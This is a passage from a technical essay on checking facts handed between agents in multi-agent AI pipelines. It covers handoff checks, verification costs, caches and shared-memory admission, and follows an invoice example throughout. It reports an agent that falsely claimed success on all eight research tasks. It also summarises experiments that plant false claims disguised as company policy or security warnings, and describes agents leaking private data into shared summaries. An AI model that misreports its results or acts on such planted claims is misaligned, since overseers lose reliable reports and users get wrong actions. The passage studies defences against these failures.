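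The paper does not identify the reference used by the checks in the third experiment. It could have been the same answer key as in the first. In that case, the 16.2% would show how well a pipeline uses corrections that are already available, but would be little evidence of how well it can find them in a company's filings, where a search might return the wrong year or table. The low rate of false alarms, one in 266, would also be unsurprising. The three checks added about 0.9 seconds, which the paper attributes to rate limiting. This matches three of the 0.3-second pauses that the software inserted between calls, so it doesn't indicate how long a real search would take.

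The fall in surviving errors is nevertheless too large to dismiss. Of the 210 errors that survived without checks, 163 disappeared when every handoff had a check. Only nine errors survived with the checks but not without them. The paper seems to have swapped two labels in these counts, but the totals show which is which.

### What the second and third checks added

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for predicting how many errors survive. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that an error gets past check *k*, then

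P(survival) = *s*<sub>1</sub> × *s*<sub>2</sub> × *s*<sub>3</sub> = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

This multiplication is valid only if *s*<sub>2</sub> is measured on errors that got past the first check, and *s*<sub>3</sub> on errors that got past the first two. The published confidence intervals suggest that the second check was instead measured on all 346 errors. Its detection rate is 51.7%, with a 95% interval from 46.2% to 57.2%, which is about the width expected from a sample of that size. Only 85 errors got past the first check, and a sample of 85 would give an interval from about 41% to 62%. The second rate therefore seems to include many errors that the first check had already caught, so the product has no clear meaning.

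The first check caught 261 errors (75.4%), and all three together caught 266 (76.9%). The later checks found only five of the 85 errors that the first one missed (about 6%). All three checks missed the other 80, which are 23.1% of the total and more than twice the share the formula predicts. The paper compares its prediction with the 16.2% of errors left in the final report, but that is a different quantity because the Writer can also remove an error by leaving out a number that no check flagged.

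All three checks used the same rule to compare numbers, so if one mishandled an unusual unit or format, the other two probably would too.

The paper calls the third check economically unjustified where resources are limited, since it detected only 10.7% of the errors. But only 24.6% of the errors remained in the Writer's text after the earlier checks, so the third check flagged roughly 44% of those present. The same calculation gives about 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Errors do seem harder to catch once the Writer has turned them into prose, but the decline is much less steep than in the published rates.

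The later checks may also have helped by repeating corrections. The first check flagged 261 errors, yet 243 of the 346 wrong numbers still appeared in the Analyst's text. At most 85 of these were errors the first check had missed, so the Analyst repeated at least 158 flagged numbers. It may have mentioned some of them alongside the corrected figure and ignored the correction for others. In the Writer's text, the share of errors still present dropped to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% in the unchecked pipeline, and the second check's warnings could explain part of that drop. Singh and Pawar's advice to invest in the first check before the others is sensible, but they did not run a version with only that check, so the data don't establish that a designer could do without the rest.

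### The first agent or the last

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Sherlock*. Their system decides which steps of a workflow to check and how to check them. To find the vulnerable steps, they altered one step at a time by changing its instructions, removing part of its context or replacing its output with a faulty one. They then reran everything downstream and measured how much less accurate the final answer became.

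Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable, but the number of later steps that read an output made almost no difference. The resulting rule checks the last step, then the first, then the middle ones in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this worked better than placing checks at random or at even intervals.

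The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Singh and Pawar planted every error at the start and looked for the best place to catch it, while Ro and colleagues looked for the step whose own faults do the most harm. No later agent can repair a fault in the last step. Their tasks also involved instructions, mathematics and programming, where a later model can sometimes work out that an earlier answer was wrong. A model can't work out Norvale's payment term by reasoning, so a false term in the middle of the pipeline would probably do more damage than these results suggest.

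It therefore makes sense to check the term before the payments agent uses it in a calculation, and to check the finished reminder against the register before anyone sends it. The second check would catch the error if a writing agent changed 45 days to 54. Unlike the end check in the finance experiment, it must be able to block the reminder.

### Before a calculation, at a hub and before a memory write

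A fact takes the least work to check just before an agent calculates with it or interprets it, so its form can matter more than its position in the pipeline. While the message still contains the payment term, "30 days", checking it takes one query and one comparison. Once the payments agent has written "ten days late", a checker needs the payment term, the invoice date and today's date to repeat the calculation. If a third agent then writes that Norvale "has been slow to pay", the checker may not recognise that the sentence depends on a payment term.

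A central agent, or hub, is another good place for a check. In the tests of agent frameworks described earlier, an error that started with a manager or supervisor reached the whole team, while most errors that started with workers stayed contained. A manager that looks up the payment term before assigning work can prevent the same mistake in several workers. Ro and colleagues found that the number of readers an output had hardly mattered in their workflows, but they measured damage to the final answer, while the framework tests counted how many agents accepted the error. The managers in the framework tests also collected results and issued instructions, so having many readers was only one reason for their influence.

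Singh and Pawar recommend checks wherever parallel agents' outputs are combined, and before any agent writes to persistent memory. They tested neither, because their pipeline was linear and had no persistent memory. The argument for checking before a memory write is still strong. If the research agent saves its 30-day figure and 40 later tasks read the entry, one check before writing would protect all of them. It would not protect a later task if Norvale had since negotiated a new term, so the entry should include the record number and look-up date. A later agent can then check the register again instead of relying on the saved figure.

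### Three policies and their price

Xie and colleagues tested a system that decides at each handoff how much checking to do. Their *governance layer* is software that intercepts every message, splits it into claims and compares each claim with a record of claims already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. For claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts, the designer can choose one of three policies:

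- *Low-intervention* passes the claim on with a tag that marks it as uncertain.
- *Balanced* verifies uncertain claims from central agents and tags the rest.
- *Strict* verifies every uncertain claim.

To verify a claim, the layer retrieves evidence from a knowledge base built for the experiment and prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge the claim. The layer is a software handoff check, backed by a store under two of the policies.

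The researchers planted one false claim per task in three frameworks and counted a task as protected if the claim did not affect the final product. They stated some claims plainly and disguised others as company policy or a security warning. The third column of the table averages the published results for the disguised claims only.

| Defence | Protected tasks | Protected tasks, disguised claims | Time per task | Tokens per task |
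|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 6% | 101 s | 13,212 |
| Low-intervention | 89% | 86% | 150 s | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 179 s | 30,947 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 215 s | 56,314 |

*Tokens* are the pieces of words that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. The paper's headline improvement, from 0.32 to over 0.89, uses self-review as its baseline rather than an unprotected team. In a separate set of runs without any defence, only 2.2% of tasks were protected, and each task used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. Those runs probably consisted mostly of disguised claims, because unprotected teams mostly ignored the plain ones. The right comparison for the 2.2% is therefore the 6% in the third column, and self-review seems to give almost no protection against a disguised claim.

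The low-intervention policy uses the fewest tokens and provides most of the benefit, even though it doesn't verify uncertain claims. Its success must depend on how much the record of confirmed claims contains at the start. The balanced policy uses about 10,000 more tokens per task and protects another 3.4% of tasks, or roughly 300,000 tokens for each additional task protected. Moving from balanced to strict takes about 1.8 million tokens for each additional task protected. This supports checking at hubs first, though the best policy also depends on how serious the consequences of a failed task are.

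More verification did not always help. In LangGraph, the strict policy protected 45% of the general-knowledge tasks from false security warnings, while low-intervention protected 82.5%. On data-analysis tasks with claims disguised as policy, strict protected 97.5% and low-intervention only 20%. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Xie and colleagues point to the way the framework routes messages. The verifier may also have sometimes confirmed a false claim, which would then enter the record and make every repetition of it look trustworthy, a problem that tagging the claim "uncertain" avoids.

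The researchers also removed parts of the strict version one at a time. When it could no longer block messages, it protected only 3.1% of tasks, even though it still examined every claim and used about 35,000 tokens. Detecting an error is of little use unless the system then stops or changes the message. The end check in the finance experiment similarly found errors that it couldn't correct.

A test of a different kind also supports enforcement, though its eight tasks are too few to give a reliable failure rate. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025), a research agent may report a result only if software finds a record of the run, the required files and the status "finished". With prompt instructions alone, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, and verification confirmed none of them. With a software check after the work, two of the eight failed verification. This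 kind of check takes very little compute because no model has to judge anything.

The protection rates measure only whether the planted claim affected the final product, so a layer could score well even if it blocked so many true claims that the team failed to do its work.

### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

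Here *p* is the probability that the claim is wrong, *c* is the probability that the check catches the error and the system corrects it, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *k* is the cost of checking. Ro and colleagues use a similar comparison to choose between kinds of check. They multiply a check's cost by a factor that expresses how much the user is willing to pay, then subtract the result from the accuracy the check adds.

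Suppose 2% of the research agent's claims are wrong and a check corrects three quarters of the errors. If a false payment term loses $200 on average, through an unjustified late fee, an apology and perhaps a lost order, checking the term saves an average of 0.02 × 0.75 × $200 = $3.00. The check is clearly worthwhile if it costs half a cent in tokens. For a background fact whose error would cost only 20 cents, the same check would save an average of 0.3 cents, so it isn't worth making.

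The cost of a check should also include false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 18% of true claims, as the commercial system described earlier did, and each rejection costs a dollar of somebody's time, false alarms add about 18 cents to every check. Checking a claim would then pay off only if at least about $12 were at risk, compared with 33 cents without false alarms. An exact comparison of two fields avoids most of this cost.

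The rule also shows why repeated checks lose value. After one check, only about 0.5% of the claims are still wrong. A second, independent check that also caught three quarters of the remaining errors would prevent another 75 cents of losses. If it caught only 6% of them, as the later checks did in the finance experiment, it would prevent 6 cents.

The values of *p* and *c* are hard to know before a pipeline has been running for some time, but the ranking of claims usually depends more on *L*, which can vary by a factor of a thousand within one message. A claim is decisive if a different value would change what the pipeline does. The payment term is decisive because it determines whether Norvale owes a late fee, but the name of the person who signed the contract probably isn't.

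The following invented token budget compares checking every claim with checking only the decisive ones. The pipeline has four handoffs, and each message contains 40 claims, of which four are decisive. The agents' own work takes 50,000 tokens. Splitting a message into claims and selecting the decisive ones takes 3,000 tokens, and each look-up takes 1,500, mostly to read the retrieved passage.

| Cost | All 40 claims | Four decisive claims |
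|---|---|---|
| Splitting and selecting, per handoff | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Look-ups, per handoff | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| All checks at four handoffs | 252,000 | 36,000 |
| Total with the agents' own work | 302,000 | 86,000 |
| False alarms if every claim is true | about 29 | about 3 |

Checking everything multiplies the pipeline's token use by six, while checking only the decisive claims adds about 70%. Two experiments suggest that splitting messages into single claims is worth keeping, even though it accounts for a third of the tokens used by selective checking. When Xie and colleagues judged whole messages instead of single claims, protection fell to 40%. In *Hallucination Cascade*, removing claim splitting from the full method raised the final hallucination score from 0.272 to 0.338, a larger increase than removing any other part caused.

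A designer can also start with a cheap check and use an expensive one only when the first is unsure. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses among several cheap checkers at each step and calls the expensive one when their scores warrant it. It reports higher accuracy at lower cost than any single checker on sets of reasoning problems. However, a first check with high overall accuracy can still miss an important kind of error. In Xie and colleagues' comparison with human labels, the larger of two local models was right 82.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 78.8%. But on a 0-to-1 score that counts each label equally, the local model got only 0.554 and GPT-4o-mini 0.772. The local model apparently did well on the most common label and poorly on at least one of the others. If it tended to miss contradictions, it would pass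 the claims that most needed a second check.

Reported savings depend on which costs the researchers count. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which compares checking every step of a coding agent with checking only selected steps, treats its small local checker as free. That may be reasonable for a company with idle hardware, but others would have to add the cost of running it.

If a check finds an error, the system has to decide what to recheck. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) studied this problem in artificial websites for training agents, where one defect can cause others. Rechecking only the parts that a defect was likely to affect raised the share of usable tasks from 70.4% to 87.4%, with almost the same number of tokens as a single general checker. In the invoice pipeline, a corrected payment term would require rechecking the due date and the late fee, but not Norvale's address.

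### When every agent reads everything

Checks add to token use that is already high. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Moving from one agent to several therefore multiplied token use by nearly four, before any independent look-ups were added. These figures come from Anthropic's own data in mid-2025 and probably differ for newer models.

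Part of this expense comes from dividing the work among agents. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans the research and assigns questions to subagents. The subagents search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings. On an internal test, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. It works well for questions with many separate parts, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A lead agent that reread every source would lose the advantage of dividing the work.

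Suppose five subagents each read 100,000 tokens and return 2,000-token summaries, which the lead agent reads. The total is 510,000 tokens. If the lead agent also reread all the sources, the total would roughly double, and the sources would not fit into the 200,000-token context that Anthropic describes. If all six agents read every source, the total would reach three million. But if the lead agent opened only the ten passages behind its decisive claims, at 500 tokens each, it would add 5,000 tokens, or about 1%.

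Some overlap is still useful, but it has to be deliberate. In the experiment with contradictory documents described earlier, workers whose sources could overlap did better than workers whose sources were strictly divided. When Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions, two subagents did the same research on current supply chains while a third studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage. The company paid for duplicate searches that it hadn't planned as a check.

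Anthropic's system also has an agent that adds citations after the research is complete. It finds the places in the documents that support the report's claims. Only one agent has to reread the sources, but by then the lead agent has already drawn its conclusions from the subagents' summaries. The post does not report how often this step exposes an unsupported claim.

Anthropic also recommends having subagents save long results in an external system and send the lead agent a short reference. This saves tokens and reduces copying errors. But the reference leads to another agent's work, so opening it is not independent grounding.

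### Reusing a look-up

If several agents need the same fact, the pipeline can keep the first result in a *cache*, a temporary store of data for reuse. Suppose five agents each need the same four facts. At 1,500 tokens per look-up, 20 separate look-ups use 30,000 tokens. If the pipeline looks up each fact once and the other four agents read it from the cache at 100 tokens per read, the total falls to 7,600.

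A cache can keep checks independent of the research agent's wording if software fills it directly from the register's reply. If an agent fills it, the cache is just shared agent memory. The software should save each value with its record number and the time of the query, and file it by customer number and date rather than by search text. If values were filed by search text, a search that once returned Norvale's expired contract would give the wrong term to every agent that asked a similar question. Agreement among five agents on a cached value still counts as only one check of the source.

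Saving a verdict is riskier than saving a record, because each agent still compares the claim with a saved record for itself. The governance layer's list of confirmed claims works like a cache of verdicts, since a claim that follows from a confirmed one can pass without another look-up. This avoids the most look-ups when agents often repeat themselves, but one wrong verdict can let through every later version of the claim.

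How long a saved value remains usable depends on how often the fact changes. If a customer's payment term changes once every two years on average, an hour-old copy has about a 1 in 17,500 chance of being out of date. If a warehouse's stock level changes every ten minutes, an hour-old copy is almost certainly wrong. The pipeline can therefore cache payment terms within a task, but it should query stock levels each time.

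### Working while the check runs

Checks take time and use tokens. In Ro and colleagues' tests, a single model-based check, such as a debate or a review by a stronger model, increased the cost of a step by up to 53.2 times and its duration by up to 28.9 times. More expensive checks did not necessarily improve accuracy. A database query is much faster, but an agent that has to search long documents and judge several passages could still delay the rest of the pipeline. Anthropic describes a similar bottleneck, in which one slow subagent can delay the whole system.

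Ro and colleagues avoid much of the delay by letting the next agents begin while the check runs. If the check confirms the output, the system keeps their work. If the check changes the output significantly, the system discards that work and restarts from the corrected version. If *m* is the probability that the check agrees with the original output, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the computation done during the check. For example, when *m* is 0.8 and the later agents use 10,000 tokens before the check finishes, the system wastes 2,000 tokens on average.

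In the tests, most checks left 60% to 80% or more of the outputs for instructions, code and mathematics unchanged, so going ahead before a check finished usually worked. Compared with waiting for each check, this cut the average time to a fully checked result by 21.9% on instruction tasks, 30.6% on mathematics and 48.7% on programming. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the checks consulted no authoritative store. If each check were a fast query to a register, there would be much less waiting time to save.

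This method is safe only for work the system can undo. The payments agent can begin drafting a reminder to Norvale while it looks up the payment term, and delete the draft when the register returns 45 days. It cannot take back a reminder it has sent, so the look-up has to finish before any letter or payment leaves the company.

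## Keeping the store authoritative

Checking the register protects the reminder to Norvale only if the register's data didn't come from an agent. If the research agent can edit customer records and saves its 30-day figure in Norvale's entry, the register becomes no more reliable than shared agent memory, and the payments agent's query only returns the research agent's claim.

This *write-back loop* gets harder to notice with each pass. One agent may copy the 30-day entry into a customer summary, and another may use it in a cash-flow forecast. An agent looking for corroboration will then find the same figure in three documents, although it all comes from one entry.

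The loop can form even if no agent can edit the register. If one search tool covers both the register and a folder of agents' reports, a query for Norvale's payment term may return a report. Alicia, the personal agent described earlier, made a similar mistake when it retrieved its own summary and cited the note that the summary was based on.

Nearly all tests of safeguards against this loop involve shared agent memory, where software or a model decides what agents may save. Only one of the experiments below lets an agent open the original records itself.

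### Separating records from findings

The most direct safeguard is to give agents accounts that can read the register but not change it. The database then rejects the research agent's edit. An instruction not to edit records would be weaker, because it works only if the agent obeys it.

Agents still need somewhere to save their work, so designers can give them a separate area with its own search tool. If one tool must search both that area and the store, software should label each result by where it is stored, since an agent could write "from the contract register" in its own report.

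Each finding also needs provenance. An entry for Norvale might give the value, the agent that wrote it, the number and version of the record it opened, the time of the look-up and the result of any check. If an entry gave "30 days" but no record number, the payments agent would know that nobody had confirmed the figure.

Not every agent can be limited to read-only access, because some pipelines exist to fill the register. For example, an agent might extract payment terms from signed contracts. The agent can propose an entry, but another process should decide whether to admit it.

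### How MemTX admits and withdraws a claim

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow an admission procedure from databases and apply it to shared agent memory. An agent first *stages* a claim, which normally hides it from other agents. Before software *commits* the claim and makes it visible, it runs four checks:

- **Evidence:** the writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
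- **Date:** the claim is valid at the present time.
- **Conflict:** the claim doesn't lose to another value for the same item, such as Norvale's payment term. A source with more authority normally prevails, and a tie between different sources goes to a user for review.
- **Dependencies:** the claim doesn't derive from another claim that the system is withdrawing.

Suppose the research agent stages "30 days" with a confidence of 0.9, and the memory has no earlier payment term for Norvale. The claim passes all four checks because none of them compares it with the contract. MemTX can keep a memory orderly and resolve conflicts between entries, but when the first claim about a fact is false, there is no earlier entry for it to conflict with.

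The confidence check seems particularly weak. In scripted runs, effectively removing it did not change any measure of safety. An agent that has misread a contract may still be quite sure of its answer.

MemTX does more once somebody discovers an error. When the system withdraws "30 days", it follows the recorded links to everything derived from that entry. It withdraws "ten days late", quarantines any customer summary that used it, and flags reversible actions for compensation. If an agent has already sent a letter, the system can only record that the letter went out. It also blocks irreversible actions while relevant drafts are uncommitted. However, the strictest form of this safeguard requires only that the memory contain at least one fully approved claim, which may be unrelated to the action.

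The researchers tested MemTX on 90 tasks, 60 with a trap and 30 without. On four of five language models, it completed 81% to 96% of the tasks, 11 to 13 percentage points more than the next best method. On the fifth, GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6%, compared with 77.8% for the best alternative. In a separate set of 24 refund episodes, it was the only method that never led any model to take an irreversible action based on a wrong value. The researchers built both MemTX and the tasks around the same six kinds of failure, so the results show that MemTX handles those failures better than the alternatives, but not how often it would help elsewhere.

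Rollback also depends on complete links. If the payments agent saves "ten days late" without naming the 30-day entry, the system has no link to follow. Software could instead record everything an agent read before it wrote a claim and treat all of it as a possible source. This would cause some unnecessary rechecks but wouldn't rely on the agent to declare its sources.

*MemTxn* (2026), a different system with a similar name, addresses another way rollback can fail. One update may change several parts of a memory, including versions, pointers and event records, so undoing only the visible value could leave the search index pointing to the wrong version. MemTxn therefore restores the complete earlier state after a fault.

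### Repetition and false support

An admission rule could require several agents to support a claim before it enters the memory, but their agreement is weak evidence if they all read the same entry.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a policy called GovMem to deal with this. GovMem groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier event, so that repetitions don't count as separate support. It then searches for contrary evidence, checks whether the claim is too general, and either promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

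In an artificial test, 59.7% of the claims admitted to memory by a rule that only counted repetitions were unsafe. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and still admitted 96% of the sound claims, while sending 15.1% of all candidates for review.

The policy was much more cautious with 120 candidates from the researchers' own project. It sent 83 to people for review and admitted 31, one of which was unsafe. It directly admitted only 44.8% of the sound claims. A simpler rule, which sent a claim for review whenever it lacked independent support, had almost the same rate of unsafe admissions (3.3%), but it admitted 88.1% of the sound claims and sent fewer candidates to people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem's more elaborate analysis brought little benefit here.

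The researchers then took 133 candidates from public records of coding agents' work. Human reviewers rejected 114, left 19 for further review and considered none safe to admit automatically. Eleven had passed the system's own verification check, but the apparent evidence was mostly routine test output, file listings and agents' accounts of their debugging. Because the researchers had deliberately selected doubtful or important cases, the result can't be used to estimate how many agent findings are worth saving, but it shows how easily software can mistake a message that looks like a successful test for evidence that a claim is true.

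### A benchmark for shared memory

Qi and colleagues prepared a test of whether false memories mislead later agents but did not run it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with their Correlated Promotion Benchmark in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. The paper has the same lead author as *MemTX*.

In the main part of the benchmark, six agents work for six rounds. In each round, they read the team's shared memory and any documents assigned to them, then propose claims for the memory. An admission policy decides which claims to add. After the last round, a separate agent answers a question using only the memory.

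In one scenario, two agents read conflicting reports about whether a county board appointed Petra Kyle or Maro Dain as its head. Two rounds later, another agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle's appointment. All the scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

They ran 100 configurations with each of four model families: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies. Two were extremes, one that admitted everything and one that admitted nothing. The other six worked as follows:

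- A *majority vote* admits a claim if a cited source supports it and no visible source contradicts it.
- A *model judge* reads the claim, its sources and the existing memory, then decides.
- An *independent-source vote* merges near-identical sources and requires at least two that remain.
- *DEPEN* gives less weight to sources that seem to copy others.
- *Review all correlated*, the simpler rule from the GovMem study, holds back claims whose support is not independent.
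- A *source-type rule* admits a claim if it has recent support from a source labelled authoritative and no contradiction.

The table shows the range across the four model families. It combines the three policies designed to discount copies, which had similar results.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
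| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Three policies against copies | 12–33% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The policies against copies refused at least 87% of the true claims. A policy can refuse many repetitions of a true claim and still keep the fact if it admits one of them. On Llama, for example, the source-type rule admitted only 13% of the true claims but still led to correct answers in 65% of the scenarios that contained a true value. The policies against copies led to far fewer correct answers, so they evidently excluded useful facts as well as repetitions.

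The source-type rule gave the best balance overall, but it needs an authoritative document. It produced correct answers 90% of the time in two kinds of scenario that supplied one, but never in a third kind, which combined a background fact with later information.

The researchers also tested parts of two published systems. Mem0, a memory system that merges duplicate entries, removed repetition but did not consistently reduce false answers. The consistency check from A-MemGuard, a defence against corrupted memories, rejected at most 18% of false claims because the sources usually supported those claims, just as Norvale's expired contract supports the 30-day figure.

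### What the answering agent did with a false memory

When the memory contained one false claim about the question and no true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of 553 tests. The result was almost the same for every model family.

That figure partly measures obedience to the instructions, which described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told the agent to use nothing else. When the memory was empty, the agent correctly declined to answer. It had no register to open and no other way to discover the error. The benchmark therefore shows why agents need independent grounding, but it doesn't test whether it would work.

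When the memory also contained the true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, and another 29% gave both values. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false value in 16% of its answers and Qwen in 60%. A correct value from a register might therefore help, especially with a stronger model. But in these tests the true claim was in the same memory as the false one, and all the scenarios included a later authoritative confirmation. An agent that receives 30 days from a colleague and 45 from the register could respond differently.

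None of the policies could withdraw a claim after admitting it, so all 1,695 false claims that entered the memory stayed there. The benchmark therefore tests admission without the kind of rollback that MemTX provides.

### Detecting copies

Copy detection predates language models. *Integrating Conflicting Data: The Role of Source Dependence* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) introduced DEPEN, a method for combining sources that contradict each other. According to the benchmark paper, DEPEN has no direct record of who copied whom, so it infers copying from how often sources agree. This requires many sources, and two accurate sources may agree because both are right. The benchmark had few sources per claim, and on three of the four model families DEPEN made exactly the same decisions as the rule that merges near-identical text.

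The researchers gave an agent a false document and a copy of it, then measured how often the answering agent repeated the false claim. Both methods failed when the text was reworded.

| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Independent-source vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| DEPEN | 0% | 65% | 72% |
| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 70% |
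| Vote with a model that compares meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Vote with perfect knowledge of copying | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The source-type rule stopped both kinds of copy when they were labeled "web text". When the reworded copy was labeled "register document", false answers rose from 0% to 70%, because the rule relied on the label and did not detect copying. This is a good reason for software to set the label from the document's location, since the rule would admit the research agent's own summary if the agent could label it "contract register".

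Comparing meaning is more promising, but even perfect copy detection can't establish that a claim is true. In a further test, two documents independently made the same false claim. The vote with perfect information about copying admitted the false claim in 95% of cases and admitted true claims with the same kind of support in 90%. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and the common-cause errors described earlier make this more likely.

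### Switching off the write-back loop

The researchers also ran the policy that admits everything with the agents unable to read the shared memory, except that the answering agent could still read it at the end. This removed the write-back loop but left the original false documents in place.

With Claude Opus 5, proposed claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per configuration, so most of what the agents had proposed resulted from reading the memory. But false entries fell only from 28 to 27 across 60 configurations, and with Qwen they stayed at 33. The share of false answers fell slightly, from 27% to 23% with Claude and from 30% to 25% with Qwen.

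The loop therefore added repetition but almost no new falsehoods. This is partly because the policy admits every claim the first time an agent proposes it, so later agreement can't make admission more likely. The loop could do more harm under a rule that waits for several agents to support a claim, but the researchers did not test that combination.

In the test, most false entries came from the documents the agents received, so stopping agents from rereading one another's conclusions would not have kept those entries out. For Norvale, a designer would need to remove expired contracts from the search results as well as prevent agents from writing to the register.

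Agents did not consistently record which shared claims they had relied on. The researchers told them to declare any shared claim that a new claim depended on, but Qwen's agents declared none for the 78 claims they proposed in the basic scenarios. A rollback system that relied on these declarations would have had few links to follow.

These results come from fictional scenarios, and the researchers report them without statistical tests. A language model judged whether each proposed claim was false, though it agreed with a human reader's independent labels on 87% of a sample. The exact percentages could change in a real pipeline, but the weakness of a policy that trusts a label is more general because it follows from how the policy works.

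### When a record changes between two reads

A store can be accurate and still give two agents different answers. Suppose that on 20 April Norvale still hasn't paid its invoice dated 1 March. At 9:00 the payments agent reads a payment term of 45 days and correctly concludes that the invoice is five days late. At 9:05 an account manager records an amendment that extends the term to 60 days for all unpaid invoices. At 9:10 an agent writing the reminder looks up the term and gets 60 days, so payment isn't due until 30 April.

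Neither agent has misread the record, but a handoff check would now report that the payments agent was wrong. The designers can handle the change in three ways.

| Reading rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads the latest version | The writing agent sees 60 days and questions the earlier conclusion | Different parts of one task may rely on different versions |
| Every agent uses a *snapshot*, a fixed copy from 9:00 | Both agents use 45 days | The reminder is consistent but out of date |
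| Agents use the snapshot, then check the latest version before an irreversible action | The agents notice the amendment and recalculate before sending | A frequently changing record may cause repeated restarts |

The third option seems best for a reminder or payment. A report on Norvale's account as of the end of March could use a single snapshot throughout, because its readers expect all the figures to describe the same moment.

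Even the latest version may not contain the right answer. If the amendment applied only to invoices issued after 20 April, the term for the March invoice would still be 45 days. The register therefore needs to store both the period each term covers and when somebody entered it. Agents can then look up which term applied to the invoice, according to the records at a particular time.

MemTX handles part of this problem. Each task starts from a snapshot, and the system rejects a commit if a conflicting value has entered the memory since then. The check can fail when an agent retries. Suppose the system rejects an agent's attempt to save 45 days because somebody has just saved 60. If the agent starts a new task and submits 45 again, the new snapshot already contains 60, so the system no longer treats 45 as late. It compares the authority of the two sources instead, and 45 may replace 60. In the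 researchers' harder tests, this gap made every method's protection against late values fail on three of the five models.

Independent grounding suggests that, after a refusal, the agent should query the register again and discard its old answer, even if it made no mistake the first time.

### Constraints that nobody checks again

Agents may not look for the latest version even when they can. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave an agent six short memories, each linked to its source record, and let it open two of the records before making a decision. This is close to independent grounding because the agent could retrieve the originals itself, although it was checking inherited memories rather than another agent's messages.

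According to one memory, a targeted discount had lost customers and the company must not use it again. A later record had withdrawn that restriction. The agent then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was an obvious option. If it opened the link, it would see both the original record and the later one.

The agents opened the link in only 20% to 23% of the main tests, but in 67% to 73% when Nakayashiki removed the restriction from the same memory. An explicit prohibition apparently made the matter look settled. The agents still followed the restriction in 75% to 77% of the tests where it was out of date.

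In the main run and its first repetition, agents that chose to open the link followed the current record in all 69 cases, while those that didn't open it did so in 3 of 231. When the experiment guaranteed that one of the two records was the relevant one, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten additional models showed the same pattern.

That intervention relied on the researcher knowing which memory was out of date, so a real system couldn't copy it directly. In a more practical approach, agents were instructed to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the options. In a version with three such memories, this instruction raised the number of decisions matching the current record from 16 of 150 to all 150. Here too, the outdated restriction applied to the most tempting option, and the instruction might work less well if the restriction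 applied to something else.

Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory did not measurably help. Three of the six records had changed, and the dates did not show which change mattered. Letting agents check more memories helped more. They opened the important record in 17% of tests when they could check two of the six, and in 89% when they could check four.

These scenarios were constructed by a single author, and they don't show how often restrictions become outdated in practice. They do suggest that designers shouldn't let the agent alone decide what to check. For Norvale, software could require a fresh look-up of any rule that permits or blocks a late fee, including rules that seem long established.

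### Different access rights

Independent grounding requires the receiving agent to have permission to read the record, but companies often restrict access to contracts. If the payments agent lacks permission, its query may return nothing, and it could wrongly conclude that Norvale has no agreed payment term. The system should distinguish "no permission" from "not found".

The company can give the payments agent a read-only view with the customer, payment term, valid dates and record number. Access to every contract would expose prices and personal details that the agent doesn't need. Software can fill the view directly from the register, so the agent gets the term without relying on the research agent. If even this view is too sensitive, a trusted service can calculate the due date and return only the result, but the payments agent must then rely on the service's calculation.

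Shared agent memory can also expose restricted information when an agent with access to a record summarises it for agents without access. MemTX tries to prevent this by making a derived entry inherit the restrictions of its source. In one group of harder tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods, including MemTX, failed every case on every model. With GPT-5.5, the agent had copied the information without declaring the source, so the software had no link to the source and could not apply its restrictions. A missing source link can therefore expose private information as well as prevent a rollback.

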